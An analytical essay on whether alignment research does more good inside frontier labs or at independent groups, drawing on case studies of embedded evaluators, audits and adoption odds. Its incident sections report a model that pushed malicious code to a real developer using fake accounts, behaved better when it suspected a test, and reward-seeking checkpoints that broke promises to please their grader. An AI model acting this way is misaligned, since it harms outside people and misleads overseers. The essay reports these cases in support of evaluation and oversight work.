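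These figures assume that every result gets used, which is false. We can correct for this by multiplying each figure by the share of projects that are ever used. Suppose labs eventually use 60% of the projects their own staff do and 30% of the projects outsiders do. At ten years the inside project then scores 0.60 and the outside one 0.41, even with its bonus of 1.5. The inside project is also ahead over every other period. But suppose the project is a piece of theory, and a lab would use only 10% of such projects done by its own staff, perhaps because it would cancel the work halfway. Then the outside project scores higher even at two years, by 0.17 to 0.08.

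Nobody knows what share of alignment research gets used when it is done inside frontier labs or outside them, and that could easily matter more than how quickly it gets used. PARC's researchers had a parent company with factories and a sales force, but Xerox still didn't bring the Alto III to market.

A safety method also has to reach rival labs, because a dangerous model could come from any of them. Suppose four labs matter equally. A method developed inside one of them reaches that lab with a median lag of one year. The other three read about it in a paper and adopt it with a median lag of three years, the same lag as for outside work. After two years, an average of 47% of the labs use the inside method, compared with 37% for the outside method. Counting all four labs therefore reduces the inside advantage from a factor of 2.03 to about 1.26. That is less than the assumed bonus for outside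 work, so the outside project is now better even at two years. If the first lab keeps its method secret and no one else discovers it, the average for the inside method falls to 19%.

This may be unfair to the labs, because a lab may take a rival lab's method more seriously than an outsider's, as the inventors in Bikard's study did with company papers. But an employee who leaves may have agreed not to take the method with them.

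So premise 5 is reasonable for someone who expects a crisis soon and has a method that a lab wants and will share. For other researchers, speed matters less.

### Access, influence and feedback

The best argument for joining a lab may be that it improves the research, whether or not the research gets used sooner. Chen argued that deployment strengthens OpenAI's science by speeding up feedback. An alignment researcher at a lab can find out within weeks that a method fails on a real model, while an outsider with a smaller model might not find out at all. John Pierce said something similar about Bell Labs, where he knew that somebody was waiting for his vacuum tubes.

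The expense of frontier models strengthens this argument. Training one in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips, according to Transformer, and the best models are closed to everyone but their developers. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, says many researchers feel they have to join a company to work on state-of-the-art models. But access varies a lot, and some company employees say they have little more than academics do. A researcher with a job offer would do well to ask how much computing power it includes.

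An insider may also influence the decision to release a model, as the Anthropic staff who reviewed Claude Opus 4.5 could. An outsider can publish an objection, but the company may have no one whose job is to answer it. Still, a new recruit is unlikely to have much say, and colleagues will soon stop listening to an employee who objects to every release. Those who do have a say have often been there for years and already care about safety, so one more person like them may add little.

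That last problem, replaceability, is the reason for the factor of 1.5 in the calculation. Competition for posts outside labs now weakens the usual argument, which is that a lab with its pick of applicants loses little when a researcher declines a job, while a neglected project elsewhere gains a whole person. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, have risen about twentyfold in three years, and its acceptance rate is nearly as low as Harvard's, so someone who takes a place there is also replaceable. A factor of 1.5 is plausible for an unusual project that only one or two people would think of doing, but for a popular topic such as interpretability, it could well be 1.

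### When fast use is the problem

The calculation also assumes that it is good when a lab uses alignment research. In *What just happened?*, a former OpenAI researcher argues that alignment researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did a great deal to make AI more capable, while telling themselves and others that they were making it safer.

The main example is ChatGPT. Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Jan Leike each had theoretical proposals for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, but their engineering work with colleagues was mostly on learning from human feedback, which made models more useful. John Schulman, another OpenAI researcher, then worked on WebGPT, which could browse the internet. He considered it partly an alignment project, because a model that looks things up might be more honest, and several researchers who cared about alignment joined him.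 Much of WebGPT's code was reused in ChatGPT, which one member of the team described as "WebGPT minus the Web". ChatGPT's success brought many billions of dollars into the race to build more powerful AI.

Christiano has defended the work on human feedback because he thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good conversations. He also argues that holding the method back would have created an "overhang". People would have underestimated AI for longer, then realised their mistake and invested all at once, so progress would have been slower at first but more abrupt later.

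The former OpenAI researcher rejects both arguments. The researcher answers the first by saying that human feedback must have mattered, since OpenAI's raters preferred even a small InstructGPT model to GPT-3. The researcher answers the second by saying that people who do something sooner can usually do more later, and that safety researchers have made the overhang argument for almost every input to AI progress they wanted to speed up.

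On ChatGPT, Christiano's position gets some support from text-davinci-002, which many careful readers took for a product of the full method. Training on examples of good answers evidently achieves much of the same result. The former researcher has the stronger argument about overhangs, because it's hard to imagine evidence that would count against Christiano's position. In any year, one can say that progress would have been worse if it had come later. The former researcher objects that people who regularly produce the opposite of what they set out to do should not have so much power, but doesn't claim to know that speeding up AI has been bad for the world.

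This is a serious objection to premise 5, since it implies that a short lag before use is a disadvantage for some alignment research. It's less clearly an argument for working outside the labs, because direct preference optimization came from outside them and also made commercial models more useful. Any published method that makes models follow instructions will also make them more valuable. For a researcher who worries about this, the choice of topic matters more than the choice of employer.

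The former researcher's other complaint does concern the employer. Christiano seems not to have criticised OpenAI publicly while he worked there, and his reputation for careful thought made the company's strategy look better. *What just happened?* accepts that most people don't criticise their boss in public, but argues that someone who leads a movement should be held to a higher standard.

Independent groups can speak more freely. Sequent's founders give this as a reason for their independence, saying they "might need to yell". But they have to raise money first. They want $100–150 million to start and hope to employ 40 to 80 people within a couple of years. Alignment nonprofits get much of their funding from a small circle of donors. The largest, Coefficient Giving, has spent more than $205 million on AI since January 2024, according to Transformer, whose main funder is also Coefficient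 Giving. A nonprofit might hesitate to criticise its main donor for the same reasons that an employee hesitates to criticise OpenAI, although the donor isn't selling a model.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

A recent dispute at OpenAI is about how far employees can go in helping others check the company. The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A week later they published an open letter in which, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), they denied mishandling sensitive information.

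OpenAI replied on 9 October that an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (quoted in ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It gave no details of what they had done.

Korbak says the company told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, the independent evaluation group. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate a July incident in which a swarm of its AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Korbak says talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced models open to monitoring, and the letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything.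 He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The letter also expresses fear that the company's statements about the case have discouraged others there from disagreeing openly about safety.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI may have had a good reason that it cannot publish without revealing the same information again, and the three researchers want to clear their names. But both accounts concern how employees handled information, and in Korbak's the recipient was an outside evaluator the company had invited. An employee who does this kind of work has to rely on the employer's view of how much to share, even though the work investigates the employer's own conduct.

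METR did publish a detailed report on the Hugging Face incident in late August, so the outside check went ahead. The dispute matters much less to people who develop training methods, since they seldom need to tell another organisation anything before the company is ready to publish. It is a reason for caution about doing one sort of safety work in-house, but it involves only one company, whose account is incomplete.

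### One incident and two investigations

The same month, a lab and an outside body published separate investigations of the same failure, which is a rarer kind of evidence. In July 2026 AISI was testing how well several models could hack into computers. Each model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left the models connected to the internet and switched off some of their safeguards.

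Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, couldn't solve one exercise by the permitted means. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it then submitted malicious code to a software project belonging to a real developer with no connection to the test. It used fake accounts to press for approval, and continued after another developer warned that the code was malicious. The project never accepted the code. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions outside the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs.

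Mythos 5 had described the developer as a simulated character. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether this was an honest mistake. A model on a long task periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary, so they took the summary from just before the attack and added facts suggesting that the developer was a real person outside the exercise. They then let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the real internet. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it still attacked in every sample, even with 16 additions. When they also inserted a section telling it not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25 samples.

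The AISI team concluded that the model probably engages in a form of motivated reasoning, finding bad reasons to believe whatever lets it finish the task. For example, it took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the developer was an AI, though many human programmers keep such a file.

They then tried eight models on 100 simulated exercises and counted how often each one tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

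| Model | Developer | Attempts to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

The figure for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs its written reasoning included the claim that the results it was getting were fabricated.

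Anthropic and AISI differ about why Anthropic's newer models did so much better. In an analysis of related incidents that September, Anthropic found no single root cause of the biased reasoning in its training, but suggested that updated training environments had helped. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment, because the newer models were also much more likely to suspect that they were in an alignment test. Mythos 5 considered this possibility in only 2% of runs. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave worse in ordinary use.

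Anthropic could examine how it had trained the model, which the AISI team could not. The team names this as a limitation, since it suspects that training which rewards finishing tasks is to blame but has only indirect evidence. Anthropic searched for the cause and didn't find it, which suggests that access alone can't settle such questions. AISI had the full written reasoning of models from two competing companies, which neither would normally show the other, so it could establish that the problem wasn't unique to Anthropic.

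Both organisations also had something at stake. Anthropic would like its newer training to be the explanation, since that would mean it had largely solved the problem. AISI chose to leave the internet connection on, so it is more comfortable reporting on the model's faults than on its own precautions, though it acknowledges those too and has since changed them. The two worked closely together and shared transcripts, so their findings aren't fully independent. AISI is also giving the transcripts to METR, which will do its own review.

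Before the incident, Anthropic had judged Mythos 5 roughly as aligned as Opus 4.8. AISI's later test produced rates of 60% for Mythos 5 and 8% for Opus 4.8. The gap seems to count against the in-house assessment, though some of it may come from a difference in ability. When Opus 4.8 stopped short of an attack, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, and it often ran out of room to continue. AISI also designed its test after it knew what to look for. Anthropic's own later tests agreed that Mythos 5 was an outlier. Even so, the people with the most access to the model didn't anticipate this failure, and everyone learned of it because an outside body had tested the model under different conditions.

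The disagreement about test awareness has continued with newer models. The system card for Mythos 5.2 reports that in 43% of audit transcripts the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice, up from 32% for Opus 5. Anthropic deserves credit for measuring this. But cheema (2026), an outsider, objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the card gives little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. Anthropic is in the best position to fill this gap because it can read the model's internal states.

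### Sorting the work

Premise 4 does not hold for all alignment research. Some of it needs a lab's training system, but some produces work that the lab does not want to use, and some investigates the lab itself.

| Kind of work | How much a lab wants it | What it needs most | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training methods for current models | A great deal | The lab's own training system | Inside, if the lab publishes |
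| Evaluation | A great deal for known faults, less for ones that might delay a release | Early access, and models from several developers | Both |
| Theory | Little | Years of steady funding | Outside |
| Audits of a lab | Little | Access, and freedom to publish | Outside |

The case for working inside frontier labs is strongest for training methods. Their value depends on whether they work at full scale alongside the rest of the training, which is difficult to test elsewhere. Direct preference optimization is an exception, because it was simple enough for its inventors to demonstrate on small models. A method that needs a lab's own data or reinforcement learning exercises would be much harder for a university to develop. The benefit of working inside also depends on publication, as the calculation with four labs suggests, because a method that one company keeps secret can make only that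 company's models safer.

Evaluation needs people both inside and outside frontier labs. A lab can test every intermediate version of a model while there is still time to retrain it. An outside group is better placed to compare developers and to try tests that nobody at the lab has thought of, or would want to bring to the people planning the launch. The Subversion Strategy test combined inside and outside work, since Redwood Research designed it and Anthropic ran it.

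Whether theorists should work inside a lab depends on a disagreement about what successful alignment will look like, which has little to do with deployers. Some researchers expect it to look like ordinary work on training large models, with close attention to how each one behaves. They would rather have theorists work on experiments at a lab, and they think research aimed at proofs will fail wherever people do it. Others expect today's methods to fail in more capable systems. They have nothing to deploy yet, so they have little reason to want a deployer, and a lab that reorganises its safety teams every year or two is poorly suited to a ten-year project. They would accept a long lag before their work is used in return for a result that nobody else is looking for.

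An in-house team can audit its own company quite honestly, as Anthropic's admission of errors over Mythos Preview suggests. But readers cannot check that the team left nothing out, and the dispute at OpenAI suggests that employees can get into trouble over what they share with someone who could check. An outside auditor, however, sees only what the lab allows. AISI tested an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 before its release, as part of a continuing collaboration with Anthropic. But in September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, calls this the first time the company had bypassed the institute.

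AISI was able to test Mythos 5.1 for its incident study, and the results were good, but it published them weeks after the model's release. An audit is most useful when a company is deciding whether to release a model, so even a short delay can make the audit too late.

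## What independent groups can do without a deployer of their own

The Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E) has had no deployer of its own since it opened in 2009. Congress modelled it on DARPA, but its parent, the US Department of Energy, buys very little of the technology ARPA-E funds, so the agency has to find customers among utilities, manufacturers and other parts of government.

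In other respects ARPA-E copied DARPA closely. According to the National Academies' *Overview of ARPA-E*, the agency's programme directors serve three-year terms and can recommend ending projects that miss their targets. Its first call for proposals drew 3,700 short applications and led to 37 funded projects. Its early budget was typically about $280 million a year, though the report that proposed the agency had recommended building up to $1 billion.

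ARPA-E tried to make up for the missing buyer with advice and introductions. Every project team writes a plan for getting its technology to market, and at the time of the National Academies' review the agency had 13 advisers to help with these plans, nearly as many as its 16 programme directors. In ITIF's interview *Talking Energy Innovation with ARPA-E’s Cheryl Martin, Part 2*, the agency's deputy director said it had signed agreements with the Defense Department, the utility Duke Energy and the Electric Power Research Institute, which gave its researchers places to test and demonstrate their equipment. The Navy had taken up five of its air-conditioning projects. Before holding a workshop or planning a programme on energy storage, ARPA-E's staff asked the Navy what it was considering in that area.

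Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues (2020), in *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E*, followed 1,287 young American clean-technology companies, including 25 that ARPA-E had funded in 2010. From 2011 to 2014, those 25 filed successful patent applications at about twice the rate of similar companies, after the researchers adjusted for age, field, earlier patents and earlier venture capital. Promising applicants that ARPA-E had turned down showed no such advantage. Neither did start-ups funded by another Energy Department office, so a government grant alone doesn't explain the difference. ARPA-E's close management may have helped, or its staff may have picked companies that would have patented a lot anyway.

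The 25 ARPA-E awardees had no clear business advantage over similar start-ups. They were about as likely to survive until 2019, be acquired or go public. After 2010, 52% of them raised venture capital, compared with 40% of other clean-technology companies, but this gap was within the margin of error once the researchers allowed for the companies' earlier records. With only 25 awardees in the sample, they may have raised anywhere from 0.7 to 5.1 times as much venture capital as similar companies. They did better than rejected applicants, either because ARPA-E helped risky companies catch up or because it had turned down the weaker ones.

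This is mildly discouraging for an alignment group. ARPA-E had money, advisers and signed agreements, and the clearest result was more inventions rather than more customers. But more than half of the companies in the study were manufacturers, which need a lot of capital before they can sell much. A training method doesn't need a factory, so an introduction to the right engineer may achieve more for an alignment group.

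### Finding out what a lab needs

An outside team can't see where a lab's training runs go wrong, so it may spend a year on a problem that nobody at the lab has. The simplest remedy is to find a specific adopter before starting, as ARPA-E did with the Navy. In alignment, the adopter would be an engineer at a lab who says what a method has to do, how much extra compute it may use, and what result would persuade the lab to try it.

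Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, has an arrangement like this with OpenAI. In November 2026 it agreed to place researchers there to monitor and debug training runs. OpenAI says the findings are mainly for its own researchers to use in making safety improvements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the help but thinks it looks a lot like contract work. That is one way this substitute can fail, because a group that works only on what its adopter asks for will do little of the research that labs neglect.

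The adopter can also leave. OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak along with Wang and Balesni. According to the open letter they wrote afterwards, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak was METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. An outside group would be wise to have a second contact and a written record of what the first one asked for.

An independent group could instead do the job of Bell's systems engineers for several labs at once. Those engineers knew what was going wrong across the telephone system. METR has had part of the necessary view. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Someone who has seen the same fault at three companies could tell university researchers that it is worth studying for a PhD, without saying which companies have it. METR's purpose was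 to assess risk, though, so a funder would have to pay for this extra work. Confidentiality agreements might also leave the description of the fault too vague to be useful. And an evaluator who recommends a method may later have to judge a model trained with it.

### Getting noticed and believed

In Bikard's study, inventors trusted a company's paper more than a university's paper on the same discovery. An outside group can't easily change its reputation, but it can show that its result holds on a model the lab cares about.

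Apollo Research did this with OpenAI in July 2026. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) examines whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to seek high scores from its grader, the automated process that evaluates its answers, instead of doing what its developers intend. This is hard to see from ordinary behaviour because, when the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that seeks only high scores will act just like one that tries to do the task.

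The researchers separated the two by changing what the model believed. They wrote many synthetic documents in two opposing versions and trained a copy of the same model on each version. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers trained the models on these claims rather than just putting them in the prompt, because a capable model might disbelieve a prompt or recognise a test. They then gave both copies a task they could finish only by breaking a promise to their supervisor.

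They used checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, from a run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The results were:

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's behavior depended far more on the grader's apparent preferences. The team tested whether it had simply become more likely to follow any document, using 14 coding evaluations and harmless preferences such as which kind of quotation marks to use. As training went on, the model increasingly followed the grader over other authorities, but its choices between two authorities that weren't graders changed comparatively little.

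The late checkpoint was not the o3 that customers used, so the released model may not break its promises this often. But the study shows that reinforcement learning at a frontier lab can produce the problem, which is much harder for the lab's engineers to dismiss than a result from a small university model. Apollo Research needed OpenAI to show this, because only OpenAI had the checkpoints.

For the same reason, other researchers can't repeat that part of the study. Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, said that repeatable tests and the evaluators' expertise matter alongside access, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports. Højmark and colleagues partly met this need by also testing gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published, so anyone with enough computing power can try the method on it. The average shift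 towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in a version of the model that had learned to cheat on its training exercises. An outside team that wants to convince engineers at several labs probably needs a result on a production model as well as one that other researchers can check.

### Somewhere to test

Open-weight models such as gpt-oss-120b are the cheapest substitute for a lab's own system. Researchers can retrain them, study their internals and publish what they find without asking the developer, and they can share the models they alter. Højmark and colleagues, for example, tested their method on a cheating model that someone else had trained, which made the test fairer. But an open model may not have the fault that a team wants to fix, or the team may not have the lab's training tasks that caused the fault.

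Computing power is the next obstacle. The Alignment Project, a fund that AISI created, typically gives each project £50,000 to £1 million and may also offer computing and expert advice. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced a grant of $7.5 million, or about £5.6 million, to the fund, which totals more than £27 million and supports research in subjects from cryptography to cognitive science. OpenAI says that labs have no comparative advantage in many useful kinds of research, and that outside work would matter especially if today's methods do not scale.

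That is an unusually direct statement from a frontier lab that some of this work should be done elsewhere. The grant helps most with theory and small experiments. Even £1 million is far too little to train a frontier model, so a team whose method works only at full scale still needs a lab.

Access to a lab's unreleased models is the hardest of these to get, and until recently it often came very late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing the final version shortly before release is not enough: a model can do harm inside the company long before then, for example by interfering with the training of its successor. The danger also depends on how well the company monitors its models, which an evaluator can't learn from the model alone. Apollo Research therefore argues that evaluators need to work inside the company with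 an employee's access.

### Evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators this kind of access, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, announced that a team from METR had begun work. The company was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. OpenAI followed in November, signing agreements with four groups.

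| Lab and evaluator | What the evaluator examines | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | The company's risks, including how much AI speeds up its research | Six staff in Anthropic's offices, with company equipment |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Whether models undermine efforts to align or control them | Six staff for four months |
| OpenAI and METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
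| OpenAI and Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Training runs, using the model's internal states | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), several researchers say that OpenAI's programme falls short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo Research's team, the team has to tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx thinks such conversations are how evaluators discover their blind spots. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) also gives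 protection against blind spots as a reason to use outside assessors.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the nonprofit acknowledges that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's and says that it and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

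Anthropic's arrangement has already produced a report. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) assessed how far AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. The report still prompted calls for new regulation, according to NPR.

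Embedded evaluators mostly help with audits and tests. They don't give a university team a way to get a new training method into a lab's next model. They may help indirectly, because someone who has spent four months watching a lab's training runs will know which methods its engineers would welcome.

### From paper to product

Once a lab's engineers believe a result, they still have to fit it into their own code. An outside group can do part of this work by publishing software that runs on an ordinary training system, along with the settings that worked and those that didn't. DPO, the Stanford method, spread partly because it needed so little new code. A lab's engineers may drop outside code the first time it breaks if nobody who knows how to run it is there to help. Transluce will be able to use some of its own tools during its pilot at OpenAI, and Goodfire will bring its own platform, so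 both groups' software will arrive at a lab with people who know how to run it.

Research probably transfers better through people, as the evidence on companies and newly hired PhDs suggested. The careers of the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed show how easily researchers move between organizations. Before joining OpenAI, Mikita Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, Jasmine Wang led a team at AISI, and Korbak worked at Anthropic. Korbak and colleagues had started a paper with people from across the industry on monitoring models' written reasoning before they joined the company, and both Korbak and Balesni continued to work on that subject at OpenAI.

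When a lab hires a researcher from an independent group, the group loses that person, and the researcher then needs permission to publish. A temporary exchange avoids some of this because the researcher returns after a few months at the lab, although what they learned there may stay confidential.

A group can also become a business and sell to several labs, as PARC's former researchers sold their work to companies other than Xerox. Mowshowitz cites a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be worth more on its own. An independent supplier can also work for OpenAI's competitors. But it has to sell what labs will pay for, so this route suits debugging tools better than audits they don't want.

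### Creating demand

All of this depends on a lab wanting the result. If it doesn't, someone else may be able to change that, as the US Secretary of Defense did when he overruled the Army about its rifle.

Lawmakers have begun to require companies to assess risks, though only in general terms. OpenAI says it wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the requirements of California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. The framework covers how OpenAI assesses and reduces the risk of catastrophic harm, including loss of control over a model. A company that has to document its assessments needs tests to put in them, which gives outside groups a chance to supply some. But a duty to assess a risk is much weaker than a duty to use a particular test, because the company still has a lot of choice about how to do the assessment.

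Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants Congress to go further. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. If Congress passed such a law, evaluators would no longer depend on an invitation that a lab could withdraw. The proposal is still an early outline, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic has signed, includes a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but a pledge is easier to interpret narrowly than a law. OpenAI presents its limited pilots as fulfilling its commitments under the accord.

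Government institutes can create demand by testing models themselves, but a company can decline to submit a model for testing before release, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1.

Insurers and large customers could be more persuasive because they have money to withhold. An insurer might charge a lab less for liability cover if an outside group had tested the lab's monitoring. A hospital chain or government department could refuse to buy a model without the results of a named test. Both would need to know enough to choose a good test, and an outside group could help by writing the contract clause. A lab might decide that one customer wasn't worth the trouble, so this would work best if several large buyers asked for the same thing.

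Job applicants are a less obvious source of demand. When recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He is not a neutral source on Anthropic's influence, but the effect is plausible because labs compete fiercely for a small number of people. An outside group could use this effect by publishing which labs have adopted a method.

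A serious weakness of required tests is that they give developers a commercial reason to train models to pass them. The reward-seeking results add to this concern, because a model that has learned to produce what its grader rewards may pass a safety test and behave differently when it detects no sign of being scored. A law that names a specific test could also keep it in use years after it stopped being informative. It would be safer to require that someone independent choose the tests and change them often.

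### What access costs

Outside groups are useful partly because they are independent of the labs, and each of these substitutes makes them less independent. An evaluator who wants to come back next year, or a researcher who hopes for a job or a grant, may soften a criticism.

METR's experience with Anthropic is moderately reassuring. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed part of the risk report Anthropic had published in February and found its conclusion inadequately supported. Among other things, METR thought a staff survey in the report provided little evidence about the overall risk. Five months later Anthropic gave METR more access. A less confident company might have looked for a gentler evaluator, and outsiders could not have known why.

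Under the agreements, Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers the cost of computing. Transluce will publish which requests for access OpenAI declined and how those refusals affected its conclusions. OpenAI can ask for redactions and doesn't allow results about unreleased models to be published, but the safety committee of its parent foundation's board receives the full findings. Transluce will also describe its working conditions according to AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which should make assessments easier to compare.

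Apollo Research can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits as an essential part of the agreement. Readers would then know that something was missing, but they still couldn't judge the evidence for themselves.

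Staff exchanges and funding need other rules. Anthropic says its evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods among its protocols. OpenAI's grant to The Alignment Project is about a fifth of the fund, and the company says it has no influence over which projects win. A pooled fund like this, where a government body chooses the projects, seems much safer than a direct grant from a lab. It would be safer still if the fund could finish its current projects even if any one lab left.

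Labs also take a risk when they share secrets with a small nonprofit, because one that holds several labs' secrets is an attractive target. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models, and in May others tried to reach its internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes that they obtained no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterwards. Working on the lab's own premises and equipment reduces this risk but makes the evaluator more dependent on the lab.

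### A twelve-month plan

Suppose four researchers at a nonprofit have a new training method that seems to make a small model care less about its grader and more about what its developers want. They want a developer to release a model trained with it within a year. They can't decide when any developer trains or releases a model, so they plan backwards from a release in month 12. If the final training and safety tests take three months and a trial takes two, a developer has to agree to the trial by the end of month 6.

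| Month | Work | When to change course |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ask engineers at three developers what would persuade them to try the method | Nobody can name a result that would |
| 2–4 | Test it on an open-weight model, including a version that has learned to cheat | It has little effect, or coding gets worse |
| 5 | Give the code to another group and ask it to repeat the main result | The other group can't |
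| 6 | Publish the paper and code, and agree a trial | No developer agrees |
| 7–8 | Help a developer try the method on one of its own checkpoints | It costs too much computing or does too little |
| 9–11 | The developer uses it in the final training of a new model and tests the result | The training starts without it |
| 12 | Release | The developer postpones the model |

The first month matters most because that is when the team gets its target. The engineers might ask for less than 2% extra computing and no measurable loss on coding tests. For the main result, the team could use the measure that Højmark and colleagues developed. Their cheating version of gpt-oss-120b shifted 86 points towards the grader and the ordinary version 33, so reducing the cheating version's shift to about 33 points would be a clear success.

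The team publishes before anyone goes to work at a developer. Once the paper and code are public, no access agreement can stop a second developer from using them, and the team can describe its method freely whatever happens in the trial. One researcher then spends months 7 and 8 at the developer, because the code will almost certainly need changes that nobody outside the developer could have predicted.

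Suppose there is a 50% chance that the method works on large models at all. If it does, suppose each developer has a 40% chance of agreeing to a trial, and the method then has a 50% chance of meeting that developer's needs and a 60% chance of being ready in time for the final training. With one developer, the chance of success is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 6%. With three developers that decide independently, the chance of success with at least one is 0.5 × (1 − 0.88³), or about 16%.

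An inside team has only one developer to persuade, but has better odds with it. If its chances of getting a trial and of being ready in time are both 80%, its overall chance is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8, which is also 16%. These figures are only illustrative, and they slightly overstate the outsiders' chance, because a method that fails one developer's trial will probably fail the others'. If all the trials would succeed or fail together, the outsiders' chance falls to 14%. They keep most of the advantage of approaching three developers, because developers differ mainly in whether and when they agree to a trial. The comparison also assumes that the outsiders know the right person at each of the three companies. If they know only one, their chance is back to 6%, so finding a second and third contact in the first month may be worth more than running another experiment.

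The team should probably include a smaller developer among the three. Mistral, a smaller lab, was the first to use DPO commercially. A small developer has fewer existing methods to protect and needs fewer people to agree. Its model may matter less for safety, but success there would give the larger labs a production result to examine. The engineers who said no in month 6 might then say yes when they plan their next model.
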